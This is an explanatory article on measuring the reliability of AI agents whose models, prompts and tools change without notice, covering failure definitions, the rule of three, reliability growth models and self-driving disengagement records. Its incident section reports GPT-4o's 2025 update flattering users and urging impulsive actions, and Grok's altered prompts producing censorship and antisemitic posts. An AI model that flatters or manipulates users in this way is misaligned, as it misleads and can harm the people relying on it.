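# Tracking the reliability of AI agents whose models, prompts and tools change without notice

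## What is being tracked, and what can change without notice?

An AI agent is software that uses a large language model to work through a task in steps. The model reads a request, chooses an action such as a web search, a database query or a refund, reads the result, and then chooses the next action, until it finishes or stops without finishing. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and run back-office work. Anyone who relies on an agent will want to know how often it fails. The obvious way to measure this is to count its failures over some period and divide by the amount of work it did.

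That arithmetic assumes that the agent running today is the same as last month's, which is often false. The language model usually runs on another company's computers, and other software reaches it through an endpoint (a named address). The provider can change what the endpoint serves without changing its name. The company that built the agent can also rewrite its instructions overnight. Engineers can handle these changes in three broad ways. They can extrapolate the trend in past failures (a reliability growth model), watch for a sudden shift in behaviour (change-point detection), or log which version handled each task and keep separate counts (version-level accounting). All three depend on knowing what a "version" consists of and what counts as a failure.

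### The layers of a configuration

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, describe the model as only one part of a deployed AI system, along with data, software, tools, memory and human oversight. In their example, a maintenance assistant retrieves an out-of-date procedure, the language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. The job goes wrong even though no single part has obviously broken.

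An agent's configuration is everything that determines how it behaves at a given moment. Usually, a provider trains and serves the model, a deployer builds an agent on it, and a user or auditor relies on the result. The table shows what each of them can normally control and see.

| Layer | What it is | Who can change it | Who can see a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The numbers the model learned in training | Provider | Provider; everyone else depends on an announcement or a new version name |
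| Serving software and routing | The programs and chips that run the model, and the rules that send each request to a server | Provider, or a cloud company that hosts the model | The company running the servers |
| Reasoning settings | How much computation the model spends before it answers, and how much randomness it uses | Deployer, within the provider's limits and defaults | Deployer sees its own settings, but can miss a new default |
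| System prompt | Standing instructions that come before the user's request | Deployer | Deployer; users only if the deployer publishes it |
| Surrounding software | The loop, filters, retries and permission checks around the model | Deployer | Deployer |
| Tool definitions | The tools on offer, their descriptions and the services behind them | Deployer, and outside companies that run the services | Deployer sees the descriptions; a change inside an outside service may show up only as errors |
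| Memory | Notes the agent keeps from earlier work | The agent as it runs, its users, the deployer | Deployer, if it keeps logs |
| Data sources | Documents, websites and databases the agent reads | Whoever edits them | Whoever edits them, and seldom anyone else |

The split shifts when one company plays two roles, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. A change to any row is silent when the person relying on the agent does not hear about it, so a change that the deployer can see may still be silent for a user.

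Providers have ordinary reasons to change the items in the first two rows. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) list faster inference software, new hardware and patches against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training). They add that a provider might also switch to compressed models that cost less to run, or to lighter models at peak hours, but they did not catch any provider doing so. Many providers offer snapshots, which are dated versions they promise to keep serving unchanged, but customers have had no practical way to check that promise. Regulators rely on it too when they assess a model once and assume the endpoint will keep serving it. Chauvin and colleagues cast doubt on that assumption when they monitored 189 endpoints and found likely changes.

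A deployer who notices a shift in an agent's behavior may not be able to tell what caused it. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) ran 25 coding prompts through seven of Anthropic's Claude models, three to five times each. One database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test on one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. They read this as a hint of an unannounced infrastructure change, but with so few runs, chance would explain it about as well. They acknowledge that new weights, a revised safety policy, altered serving software and randomness can look alike from outside.

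### Silent changes in 2025

Companies sometimes explain afterwards what they changed. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that gave GPT-4o new weights. OpenAI began rolling it out in ChatGPT on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday, staff patched the system prompt to reduce the effect, and on Monday they started restoring the older model, which took about a day. Someone who used ChatGPT every day that week could have used the old weights, the new weights, the new weights with a patched prompt, and then the old weights again, all under the name GPT-4o.

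OpenAI had not proactively announced the update because it expected the change to be subtle. By then it had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since the model's launch in May 2024. Before the update launched, offline evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched anyway. The update combined several training changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal (a score that training pushes the model to raise) based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the combination caused the problem.

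In the summer of 2025, three overlapping bugs in Anthropic's serving layer changed Claude's behaviour without the company intending it. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), a report on the company's post-mortem, a routing error affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour, on 31 August. A server misconfiguration corrupted some output from Sonnet 4 and two Opus models from 25 August, and a compiler fault affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. In its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic dated one Sonnet 4 bug from 5 August to 4 September, with the impact growing from 29 August, which fits the routing error. The company thanked users for detailed reports that helped it find the bugs. It also said that it never intentionally degrades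 quality because of demand, though failures count the same whether or not the change behind them was intended.

The routing error also spoils the convenient picture in which an agent has one configuration per date. In the same hour, under the same model name, most requests went through normally and some did not. Suppose a share w of requests takes a faulty path and fails at rate p₁, while the rest fail at rate p₀. An outside observer then measures

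(1 − w)p₀ + wp₁.

If a share w = 0.16 of requests, the figure from the worst hour, face a risk of p₁ = 10% and the rest face p₀ = 2%, the measured rate is about 3.3%, although no request in either group faces that risk. The values of p₀ and p₁ are invented for illustration.

Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, had its prompt changed at least twice in 2025. In February, it briefly censored sources that said Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI co-founder blamed an employee who had pushed an unapproved prompt change, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025). On 14 May, someone altered the prompt again, and Grok began raising "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. In a statement that VentureBeat reprinted, xAI admitted that the change had bypassed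 its code review and promised that it would now publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a public code-hosting site.

The July episode was worse. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update to code upstream of the bot pulled in obsolete instructions, and Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praise of Hitler. According to xAI's account in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the update stayed live for 16 hours. Staff had to experiment with the instructions to work out which lines were responsible. NDTV reported that xAI said the cause was independent of the underlying language model, so an observer who tracked only model versions would have missed the change.

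The public prompt log, which xAI was updating by hand, was not much better. It did show that xAI had told the bot over the 4 July weekend not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, as Czopek (2025) pointed out in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* But when Willison checked the published history in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, it was missing one of the lines that xAI itself blamed, about not being afraid to offend people who are politically correct.

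### Failure, exposure and operational profile

Comparing an agent before and after a change requires a definition of failure. A failure is an event that someone has defined in advance as unacceptable, whether a wrong result or an unsafe action. Bad behavior that no one has defined this way is not counted. For example, OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy in April 2025, so that month's update could be sycophantic without failing any launch test.

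Pan and colleagues want the definition to cover both an agent's result and how the agent reached it, including unauthorised actions, privacy breaches and unsafe use of tools. They would also count an agent as successful if it recognises that its reasoning is incomplete and hands over to a human. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, leaves that to the assessor, who has to state whether handing over is acceptable for the service. The choice matters when a provider makes its model more cautious. Wrong answers fall and refusals rise, so the failure rate may go down or up depending on which of them the definition includes.

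Exposure is the amount of use over which failures are counted, measured in tasks, hours, tool calls or, for a self-driving car, miles. The failure rate is failures divided by exposure, for a stated configuration and kind of use. Pan and colleagues studied 479 occasions on which self-driving cars from four companies dropped out of autonomous mode on Californian roads between December 2017 and November 2019. They found that ranking the companies by total events gave a different order from ranking them by events per mile. Public collections of AI incidents usually can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because few of them record the amount of use during which the incidents occurred.

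The unit used to measure an agent's reliability, such as failures per task, can create or hide a change. Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* describes a pattern on one suite of tasks in which success falls exponentially with task length, as if each agent had a half-life. An agent with a half-life of one hour succeeds on about 93% of six-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 25% of two-hour tasks. If it is given longer tasks, its failures per task rise even though its configuration is the same. Nobody knows how widely the pattern holds, but the choice of unit matters even if the exact curve is different.

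The mix of tasks and users that an agent meets in practice is its operational profile. Zhao takes the term from traditional software engineering, where a program with a fixed bug fails often for one user and never for another, because only the first user's inputs trigger it. If πₖ is the share of tasks of type k and pₖ is the failure rate on that type, the overall failure rate is

p = π₁p₁ + π₂p₂ + … , with the shares adding up to 1.

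Zhao's illustration comes from earlier work in which GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test set and 55.2% on another. With those scores, the formula gives a failure rate of about 13% for a user whose tasks are nine parts the first kind to one part the second, and about 41% for the reverse mix, even though the model is identical. Nobody measured these mixes in real use, and the earlier work's mixes were also illustrative, so the example shows only how much the profile *can* matter. OpenAI faced a similar problem with users' differing preferences in 2025. In its first statement on the GPT-4o update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company conceded that one default personality could not suit the preferences of 500 million weekly users.

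The profile also explains why a bug count is a poor guide to reliability. Zhao describes a classic study of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the known faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Removing a hundred such faults lowers the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years lowers it by 0.2. A deployer who announces dozens of fixes to an agent may therefore have barely reduced how often it fails for customers.

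Performance also varies with prompt wording within a single task type. Zhao cites an experiment in which the accuracy of one open model, LLaMA-2-13B, differed by up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning. The experiment did not measure which formats real users type, so it does not show how often this variation hurts them.

Pan and colleagues require a reliability claim to state what counts as a failure, the operating conditions it covers, and the evidence behind it. The conditions include the intended users, the kinds of input and the assumptions about tools. The evidence has to come from the exact configuration in use, and it holds only while the operating conditions stay materially the same. When a prompt, policy, model, tool or workflow changes, they want the deployer to document the change and retest the parts it affects.

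Zhao illustrates what a compliant claim might look like for an imaginary customer-support assistant. The claim applies to a particular version of the service and to customers with a stated operational profile, and its unit is one billing-dispute conversation. The assessor accepts the version only if the 95% upper bound on the probability of a serious failure is below 2.5%, and the acceptance holds only for a set period and within set limits on change. This claim is much more cumbersome than "our agent is 98% accurate", but it is specific enough for someone to check.

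### Why benchmark accuracy is not enough

A benchmark score is the average success rate on a fixed set of test tasks. Subtracting it from 100% gives the failure rate on those tasks, which may differ from the rate users experience. Zhao argues that developers often choose benchmark tasks because they are hard or revealing, which suits finding faults but not estimating how often users will encounter them. For that estimate, the test tasks have to resemble the operational profile, or the assessor has to reweight the results to match it.

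In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) raise a different objection, that an average hides how an agent fails. They took four dimensions from aviation, nuclear and automotive engineering: consistency across repeated runs, robustness to faults and rewording, predictability (whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results) and safety (here meaning only that harm is limited when something goes wrong). They split these into twelve metrics and applied them to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released over 24 months. Each model attempted 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench, five times each. In further runs, the researchers reworded the instructions, changed data formats and injected tool faults with a probability of 20%.

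The metric for outcome consistency measures reliability separately from accuracy. If an agent succeeds on a share p̂ of its attempts at a task, the task scores (2p̂ − 1)², and the metric is the average over all tasks. Five successes out of five score 1, and so do five failures, while three successes out of five score 0.04. Two agents that are both 60% accurate can therefore score very differently. An agent that always succeeds on the same 60% of tasks and always fails the rest scores 1, while one with a 60% chance of success on every task would score 0.04 with enough runs. A deployer can avoid giving the first agent the tasks it fails, but the second may fail on any task. Using only five runs per task somewhat overstates the consistency of inconsistent agents. A task with a 50% chance of success scores 0.2 on average over five runs, although its true value is 0.

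Overall reliability, averaged over consistency, robustness and predictability, rose only slightly across those 24 months, even as the models became substantially more accurate. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Newer models were better at matching confidence to results and broke fewer rules, but outcome consistency stayed low. Most models handled broken tools well, yet many still did worse when someone rephrased an instruction. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that two benchmarks, with one software set-up for each, are a narrow base, and a different set-up could give a different reliability profile.

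The low consistency makes silent changes hard to spot. The researchers set the models' randomness to zero wherever the provider allowed it, but outcomes still varied, for reasons such as other traffic on the same servers. So an agent that completed a task yesterday and fails it today may not have changed.

"Reliability" has two meanings in this literature. In *New Paper*, a plain-language account of their work, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan use "accuracy" for how often a system fails and "reliability" for how it fails. Pan and colleagues and Zhao keep the older engineering meaning, which centers on the probability of failure in use. The tracking methods mostly measure that probability, but the nature of the failures still matters to the people affected by them.

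### What a clean record supports

Suppose an agent has completed n tasks without a single failure. Its failure rate need not be zero, since it may have been lucky. If the tasks are independent and each fails with probability p, the chance of a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. To get a 95% upper bound, find the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is called the rule of three. A hundred tasks without a failure support a bound of about 3%, and a thousand support 0.3%. Zhao's hypothetical support assistant, with its 2.5% threshold, would need about 120 conversations without a serious failure. A single failure raises the bound to roughly 4.7/n.

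Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan think an agent doing high-stakes autonomous work would need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before they would stop worrying about how it fails. By the rule of three, demonstrating accuracy in that range takes between 3,000 and 300,000 consecutive tasks without a failure.

All of this holds only if every task came from the same configuration and the same operational profile. Suppose an agent has completed a thousand tasks without a failure, but the provider replaced the model before the last fifty. The upper bound on the current agent's failure rate is about 6%, not 0.3%, unless a separate argument justifies counting the earlier tasks. A change in how the agent is used has a similar effect. If only 20 of the thousand tasks were refunds, the record bounds the failure rate on refunds at about 14%, and a customer who sends the agent only refunds should use that figure.

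Failures of the other assumptions can be harder to notice. Tasks that share a user, a document or a faulty server tend to succeed or fail together, and Zhao warns that 2,000 such observations may carry far less information than 2,000 independent ones. The judge must also be accurate. If reviewers notice only half of the failures, the bound doubles to 6/n.

An agent that handles 200 tasks a week and whose configuration changes every three weeks completes 600 tasks per configuration. Under the rule, even a flawless record over those 600 tasks supports an upper bound of only 0.5% on the failure rate, and by then the next change is due. A bound of 0.1% would take 15 weeks without a failure, during which the configuration would change about five times. If each change resets the record, nobody can show from the agent's record in use that it fails less than once in a thousand tasks. If the changes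 are mostly repairs, though, earlier failures should give some evidence of where the rate is heading, which raises the question of whether anyone can use that history without assuming that the agent stayed the same.

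## Can reliability growth models track an agent that is constantly being changed?

Engineers faced a milder version of this problem long before language models. A program under test changes whenever someone fixes a bug, so its failure record spans several versions. Reliability growth models use the trend across those versions. If each repair removes a fault, failures should become less frequent, and an engineer can fit a curve to the trend and extend it. But these models describe changes that engineers make in response to failures, and many changes to an agent's configuration have nothing to do with its failures.

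### How past failures become a forecast

Most growth models start from a non-homogeneous Poisson process. To see what that is, begin with an agent that fails at a constant rate of λ failures a week. Cut time into very short slices of length Δ. In each slice the agent fails once with probability of about λΔ, almost never fails twice, and does so independently of every other slice. The number of failures in t weeks then follows a Poisson distribution with mean λt, so the probability of exactly k failures is

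P(k) = e^(−λt) (λt)ᵏ / k!

"Non-homogeneous" means that the rate may vary with time. The expected number of failures up to time t, written m(t), is the area under the rate curve up to that time. The number of failures between times s and t is then Poisson with mean m(t) − m(s), and the chance of none is e^(−[m(t) − m(s)]). The variance of a Poisson count equals its mean, so a month with nine expected failures will usually have between three and fifteen. A growth model is a formula for m(t) with a few unknown numbers, which the engineer estimates from the dates of past failures.

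The Goel-Okumoto model supposes that the software starts with a stock of faults, a on average. Each fault still present causes a failure at rate b, and someone then removes it. Once m faults have gone, a − m remain, so

dm/dt = b(a − m).

With m(0) = 0, the solution is m(t) = a(1 − e^(−bt)). Its slope, a·b·e^(−bt), is the failure intensity, or the failure rate expected at time t. For example, an agent with a = 60 and b = 0.1 per week starts out failing six times a week. By week 20 it should have failed about 52 times, leaving about 8 faults and a rate of about 0.8 failures a week.

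The Musa-Okumoto model does not assume a fixed stock of faults. Each repair cuts the failure rate by roughly the same fraction, so early repairs help much more than late ones. That fits the old IBM finding that many faults almost never cause a failure. In the power-law model, or Crow-AMSAA, the expected total number of failures is proportional to time raised to a power g. Failures become less frequent if g is below 1, stay steady if it is 1 and become more frequent if it is above 1. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) traces the model to military programmes and notes that it too assumes fixes after failures. *Software Testing Models Against Information Security Requirements* (2013) lists the three formulas among more than a dozen.

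The choice of model matters. The parameters in the table make all three models agree on the example at week 20, with 52 failures so far and a current rate of 0.8 failures a week.

| Model | Expected failures by time t | Failure rate at time t | Forecast failures, weeks 20 to 40 | Forecast weekly rate at week 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goel-Okumoto | a(1 − e^(−bt)) | a·b·e^(−bt) | 7 | 0.11 |
| Musa-Okumoto | (1/θ) ln(1 + λ₀θt) | λ₀/(1 + λ₀θt) | 11 | 0.42 |
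| Power law | c·t^g | c·g·t^(g−1) | 13 | 0.50 |

By week 40 the highest forecast is more than four times the lowest, even though nothing has gone wrong and nobody has changed anything without notice.

### What a silent change does to the assumptions

Suppose that at week 20 the provider replaces the agent's language model without notice, and the new one introduces 30 faults. The Goel-Okumoto model assumes that the total number of faults is fixed, which would leave 8 at this point. There are actually 38, so the true rate is about 3.8 failures a week. The forecast stays at 0.8 a week because it depends only on failures that have already happened.

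The model is also slow to catch up once failures arrive. Over the next four weeks the agent should fail about 13 times, but the old curve predicted fewer than 3 failures. If failures arrive exactly as expected and an engineer refits the model to all 24 weeks, it estimates the current rate at about 1.5 failures a week, while the true rate is 2.6. The estimate is too low because the 52 failures from before the change still dominate the fit. The other two models don't assume a fixed stock of faults, but they have the same problem because their curves describe steady improvement and can't represent a sudden jump in the failure rate.

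Reliability growth models also assume that a repair removes a fault for good. That assumption failed at xAI in July 2025, when a code update brought back obsolete instructions. It can also fail when a deployer repairs an agent by adding a line to its system prompt. The line may work only with the language model on which the deployer tested it, so the old failure can return if the provider changes that model, even if the prompt stays the same.

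Reliability growth models also assume stable use, and any shift in the operational profile violates that assumption. For example, if a deployer diverts hard tasks to human staff, the agent's failure rate falls even though nobody has repaired anything.

Finally, somebody has to record exposure, or how much work the agent does. Measuring it in weeks, as in the example, works only if the agent does the same amount of work every week. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) instead defines reliability over a number of future tasks, which suits software that works on demand. Units smaller than a task can mislead. Suppose a deployer counts failures per tool call, and a silent update makes the agent check every search twice, doubling its calls. If the same share of tasks fails as before, failures per call halve, and the curve shows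 reliability growth even though customers would notice no improvement.

An agent also may not have "faults" in the old sense, since the same configuration can fail a task today and complete it tomorrow. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) partly connects this kind of variation to reliability growth models. It treats each run as a chain of steps, such as planning or calling a tool, with a fixed probability of moving from one kind of step to the next or of ending in success or failure. The Goel-Okumoto form emerges as a limiting case when failures are rare. On seven simulated agent frameworks, the fitted chains matched the success curves of held-out runs to within about five percentage points, but the method has not yet been validated on raw logs from standard agent benchmarks. Because the chain's probabilities must stay fixed, the paper recommends splitting the logs into segments whenever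 its statistical checks fail. For an agent that keeps changing, this breaks up the single long record that a growth model needs.

### Evidence from self-driving cars

Pan and colleagues found no long field record of an agent's failures that also includes its exposure (how much it was used). Records from self-driving cars are the closest substitute, because companies keep updating the cars' software while testing them on public roads. California requires those companies to report the miles driven and each disengagement, which is when a car leaves autonomous mode or its safety driver takes over.

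*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) applied eight reliability growth models to 51 months of Waymo's reports, which contain 528 disengagements. After each disengagement, the models predicted how far the cars would drive before the next one. Their predictions differed, and most of the models were biased. Goel-Okumoto was too optimistic, while Musa-Okumoto was the best calibrated, meaning that events it gave a 30% chance happened about 30% of the time. The researchers then corrected each model for its own past errors. Most of the forecasts converged on a median of about 7,000 to 8,000 miles to the next disengagement, but Goel-Okumoto remained an outlier, and after the 400th disengagement it predicted less accurately than the others shown.

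This is decent evidence that a growth model can follow a system through many updates if failures are plentiful and someone keeps checking the forecasts. One weakness is that Waymo's reports gave only monthly totals, so the researchers placed each month's disengagements at random to generate the distances between them. They repeated this random placement to check that the results did not depend on it, but it still erases any bursts of failures within a month.

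From December 2017 the reports gave exact dates. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (Hong, Min and colleagues, 2021) modelled two years of this data, covering the 479 disengagements at Waymo, Cruise, Pony AI and Zoox. It modelled each car separately, assuming that its expected disengagements were proportional to its mileage. In the best-fitting curves, Waymo's rate fell from nearly 0.1 disengagements per thousand miles to about 0.05, and Cruise's fell from 0.2 to about 0.05. Pony AI's fell from 10 to about 0.1, but all of its events in the first 200 days came from two cars that drove about ten miles a day. Zoox's rate stayed at about 0.6.

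Pan and colleagues, who include Yili Hong from the earlier study, went back to these events in 2026. They took the files from DR-AIR, the public repository that *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (2025) introduced. For each company, they added up disengagements by month and fitted

expected disengagements in month t = miles driven × e^(α + βt),

where a negative β means fewer disengagements per mile as time goes on. They then checked whether the monthly counts scattered around this trend as much as a Poisson process allows. Their measure of scatter, φ, is about 1 if so. A value of 2 means that the variance is twice what it should be, which statisticians call overdispersion, and the standard error of β has to grow by a factor of √2 to reflect it.

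| Company | Disengagements | φ | β | Standard error, adjusted | Change in rate per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 2.03 | −0.021 | 0.016 | −2.1% |
| Cruise | 154 | 1.09 | −0.072 | 0.012 | −7.0% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 2.99 | −0.146 | 0.042 | −13.6% |
| Zoox | 58 | 1.12 | +0.008 | 0.023 | +0.8% |

Before the adjustment, Waymo's standard error was 0.011, so its slope was nearly two standard errors below zero and looked like weak evidence of improvement. After the adjustment, the slope is only 1.3 standard errors from zero. Cruise and Pony AI still improve, and Zoox is still flat. Pan and colleagues conclude that Waymo's result justifies further monitoring but does not justify announcing progress.

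Waymo's cars may still have improved. The 95% interval for its slope runs from about −5% to +1% a month, so over two years the data are consistent with anything from a fall of about 70% to a rise of nearly 30%. Adjusting the standard error also does not explain the extra scatter. Pan and colleagues mention clustered months, changes in the fleet and a shifting mix of routes as possible causes, but a series of software versions with different failure rates would produce the same pattern. Hong and colleagues' results also point to that explanation, since a flexible curve with no preset shape fitted Waymo's record clearly better than any of their standard growth curves.

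*Applicability of Software Reliability Growth Models to Open Source Software* (2022) recommends checking for a growth trend before fitting a reliability growth model, because the results may be unreasonable without one. Based on Pan and colleagues' figures, Cruise's two years of data would pass this test, but Waymo's would not.

### The latest update is the one that counts

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) argues that even a real fall in the failure rate shows only that updates help on average, not that each one helps. Passengers in a self-driving car depend on the latest update, which a growth model has the least evidence about because its accurate forecasts were all for earlier updates. The latest update could break the trend, or even raise the failure rate drastically, and the forecast would stay the same until a failure came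 surprisingly early.

A reliability growth model with a good track record can still be badly wrong after the next update. Suppose, for illustration, that 19 in 20 updates keep the failure rate on trend and 1 in 20 multiplies it by ten. A model that follows the trend will look accurate nearly all the time. But just after the next update, the expected failure rate is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.45 times the forecast, and there is a 5% chance that it is ten times the forecast.

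This objection is much stronger for rare, serious accidents than for the everyday errors of a busy customer-service agent. The agent in the earlier example, with 3.8 failures a week, will on average have its first failure within two days of the silent change. But if an agent makes a catastrophic mistake once every two years, and an update makes such mistakes five times as frequent, the average wait for the first one after the update is nearly five months.

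Zhao and colleagues add that disengagements are a poor measure of safety. A nervous driver takes over when there is no danger, and a dangerous moment goes unrecorded if neither the car nor the driver notices it. As the car improves, drivers may also trust it more, and the count could fall partly because they watch it less. An agent's failure count has the same weakness if it depends on human reviewers who intervene less as they come to trust the agent.

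A sound argument that every update makes the system safer would answer the objection, but Zhao and colleagues say that nobody has yet invented one and that it may be infeasible. Making that argument looks even harder for an agent, because a deployer who does not know about some changes cannot argue that all of them were improvements.

They do see two good uses for the trend. One is planning, such as deciding how much road testing to schedule. A company could use an agent's trend to decide how many staff it will need next month to clean up after failures. A bad forecast would cost the company money, but the forecast would not be used to certify anything as safe. The other use is as a prior, a starting estimate that an assessor revises with test results from the new version. The assessor would use conservative Bayesian inference, which guards against overoptimistic priors.

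The second use requires more than growth models have achieved so far. The failure data would need cleaning, and the model's most confident predictions would have to be right as often as claimed, which is hard to check. Over 528 predictions, such as those for Waymo, a model that claims 99% confidence should be wrong about 5 times if it is well calibrated and about 11 times if it is right only 98% of the time. Chance could easily hide a difference that small.

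### Letting repairs add faults

Other replies change the model itself, most simply by dropping the assumption that repairs are perfect. *New Failure Rate Model for Iterative Software Development Life Cycle Process* (2019) gives each repair a probability p of removing a fault and a probability r of introducing one, so progress depends on p − r. If p is 0.9 and r is 0.3, each repair removes a net 0.6 faults on average. If r exceeds p, repairs add more faults than they remove on average, and the software gets worse.

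Another version lets new faults arrive steadily. If the total grows as a(1 + αt), the Goel-Okumoto reasoning gives a formula that *Selecting Best Software Reliability Growth Models* (2020) lists among its imperfect-debugging models:

m(t) = a(1 − e^(−bt))(1 − α/b) + αat.

The failure rate now levels off at αa instead of falling to zero. At that level, engineers remove old faults as fast as new ones arrive. In the running example, α = 0.01 per week means 0.6 new faults a week. The failure rate at week 20 is about 1.3 a week instead of 0.8, and it never drops below 0.6.

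This is a more believable picture of software that ships updates every week, and some field evidence supports it. *Evaluation of a Foundational Model and Stochastic Models* (Yim, 2025) studied seven years of outages in machine-learning services that reach billions of devices. The monthly count rose, fell and levelled off at different times, with a marked improvement after about 40 months. Yim compared the record with 56 standard statistical distributions, and the best fits had two parameters. He concludes that one-parameter growth models are too simple for such services because developers keep introducing defects at one rate and removing them at another.

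The conclusion is plausible, but the test behind it is weak. Yim fitted general-purpose distributions rather than comparing growth models directly, and Goel-Okumoto already has two parameters. In the monthly data, even a uniform distribution passed the test easily.

His forecasting results are more useful. Over six years of monthly totals, a large pretrained forecasting model had the smallest errors, but its average error was only 1.3% lower than that of a plain average of the previous six months. In the last two years, which were calmer, the best moving average beat the pretrained model by about 13%. A moving average doesn't model faults or repairs, but it discards old data, which may help more than a theory of debugging when the system keeps changing.

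Yim's breakdown of causes also suggests that a "version" should cover more than the machine-learning component. Over the last three years, staff linked 18.6% of outages to experiments, 11.3% to data and 9.0% to migrations, but only 2.9% to machine learning. More than half of the outages had no label, so the true shares could differ. But a growth model that tracked only changes to the machine-learning component would still have missed many of the changes linked to outages.

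None of these models would have accounted for the 30 faults that arrived at once in week 20. They assume that new faults appear evenly over time or result from repairs, but replacing a language model can introduce many faults at once without any repair.

### Letting the curve break

Growth models with change points allow for a sudden shift. *Three-Stage Adjusted Regression Forecasting (TSARF) for Software Defect Prediction* (2024) cites several, dating back to at least 2005, including models for software whose testing environment changes several times. In the running example, an engineer could fit a curve that breaks at week 20 and then re-estimate the stock of faults. If the engineer knows the date of the break and that b is still 0.1, an estimate based on the 13 or so failures in the next four weeks will on average equal the true current rate, 2.6 a week. The 95% interval is wide, though,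 from about 1.1 to 4.0, and it gets wider if the engineer also has to estimate b or the date of the break. Fitting a break afterwards is also a different task from detecting one while failures are still coming in.

A more flexible model may handle changes better without an explicit break. *The First 50 Years of Software Reliability Engineering* (2019) reports that Rawat (2017) tried two growth models on software developed in frequent releases, treating each release separately. A version of Musa's model did better than the Poisson-process alternative, which Rawat attributed to its ability to adjust to substantial changes. This is one comparison on ordinary software, so it justifies little more than trying the Musa family first.

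Every extra parameter also makes it easier to find a shape in the data that is not there. Huynh (2026), in *An Executable Audit of Software Reliability Growth Models*, separates three claims that analysts tend to confuse: that a model is mathematically valid, that the fitted curve has a certain shape, and that the true failure process has that shape. Many growth curves are S-shaped, with failures speeding up until a turning point and then slowing down. The shape matters because reliability starts to grow at that turning point.

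One of Huynh's examples uses an IBM record of 46 failures over 21 days. He fitted a curve to the first 14 days, and within those days the failure rate only rises. If the curve is extended to day 21, the rate starts to fall at about day 14.6, so the predicted improvement lies entirely after the data he fitted. The curve forecast 19 failures for the last week, and there were 16, so a decent forecast did not require knowing whether the failure rate would really start to fall.

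Huynh also simulated 1,000 failure histories whose true shape he knew. In 355 of them, the fitted curve had the wrong number of turning points. In 200 of the histories, the turning point lay at the edge of the observation period. For those 200, a procedure for judging the true shape gave a definite answer only 22 times, and 11 of those answers were wrong. He deliberately chose hard cases and tested only one procedure, so these error rates don't apply to growth models in general. But anyone asking whether an agent has just started to improve is looking for a turning point at the edge of the data.

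The forecasts were also sensitive to fitting choices. On three published failure histories, Huynh compared fits that left two parameters free with fits that forced them to be equal. The forecasts differed by more than 5% in 17 of 18 comparisons. Anyone who deploys an agent and reports a reliability growth forecast for it should therefore also report the fitting choices and, ideally, how the forecast changes under different ones.

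### Putting the version into the model

Pan and colleagues propose a more direct remedy, which is to include the configuration as an explanation for the failures. Their suggested covariates (recorded factors that may shift the failure rate) are the model version, document collection, tools, memory policy and the way in which agents connect to one another. In its simplest form, such a model might be

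log(failure rate) = α + βt + γv,

where v is 0 before a particular change and 1 after it. The term βt captures the general trend, and e^γ is the factor by which the change multiplied the failure rate. For the silent change at week 20, where the rate jumped from 0.8 to 3.8, e^γ is about 4.7.

This answers part of the objection about the latest update, because the model lets each version have its own effect instead of assuming that it continues the trend. But the model cannot estimate that effect until the version has been in use. With k failures since the change, the standard error of γ is at least about 1/√k. Four failures leave the multiplier uncertain by a factor of 2.7 in either direction, and sixteen by a factor of 1.6. An agent that fails 0.8 times a week and changes every three weeks produces only two or three failures per version, so separate estimates of γ for each version would be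 very rough.

Deployers can reduce the number of separate effects they have to estimate by assuming that similar changes have similar effects, for example that small prompt edits matter less than a new language model, but they need evidence for that assumption. A reliability growth model also cannot separate the effects of changes that always happen together. If a provider replaces the language model on the same day as the deployer rewrites the prompt, the deployer cannot tell from the failure record alone which change made the agent less reliable.

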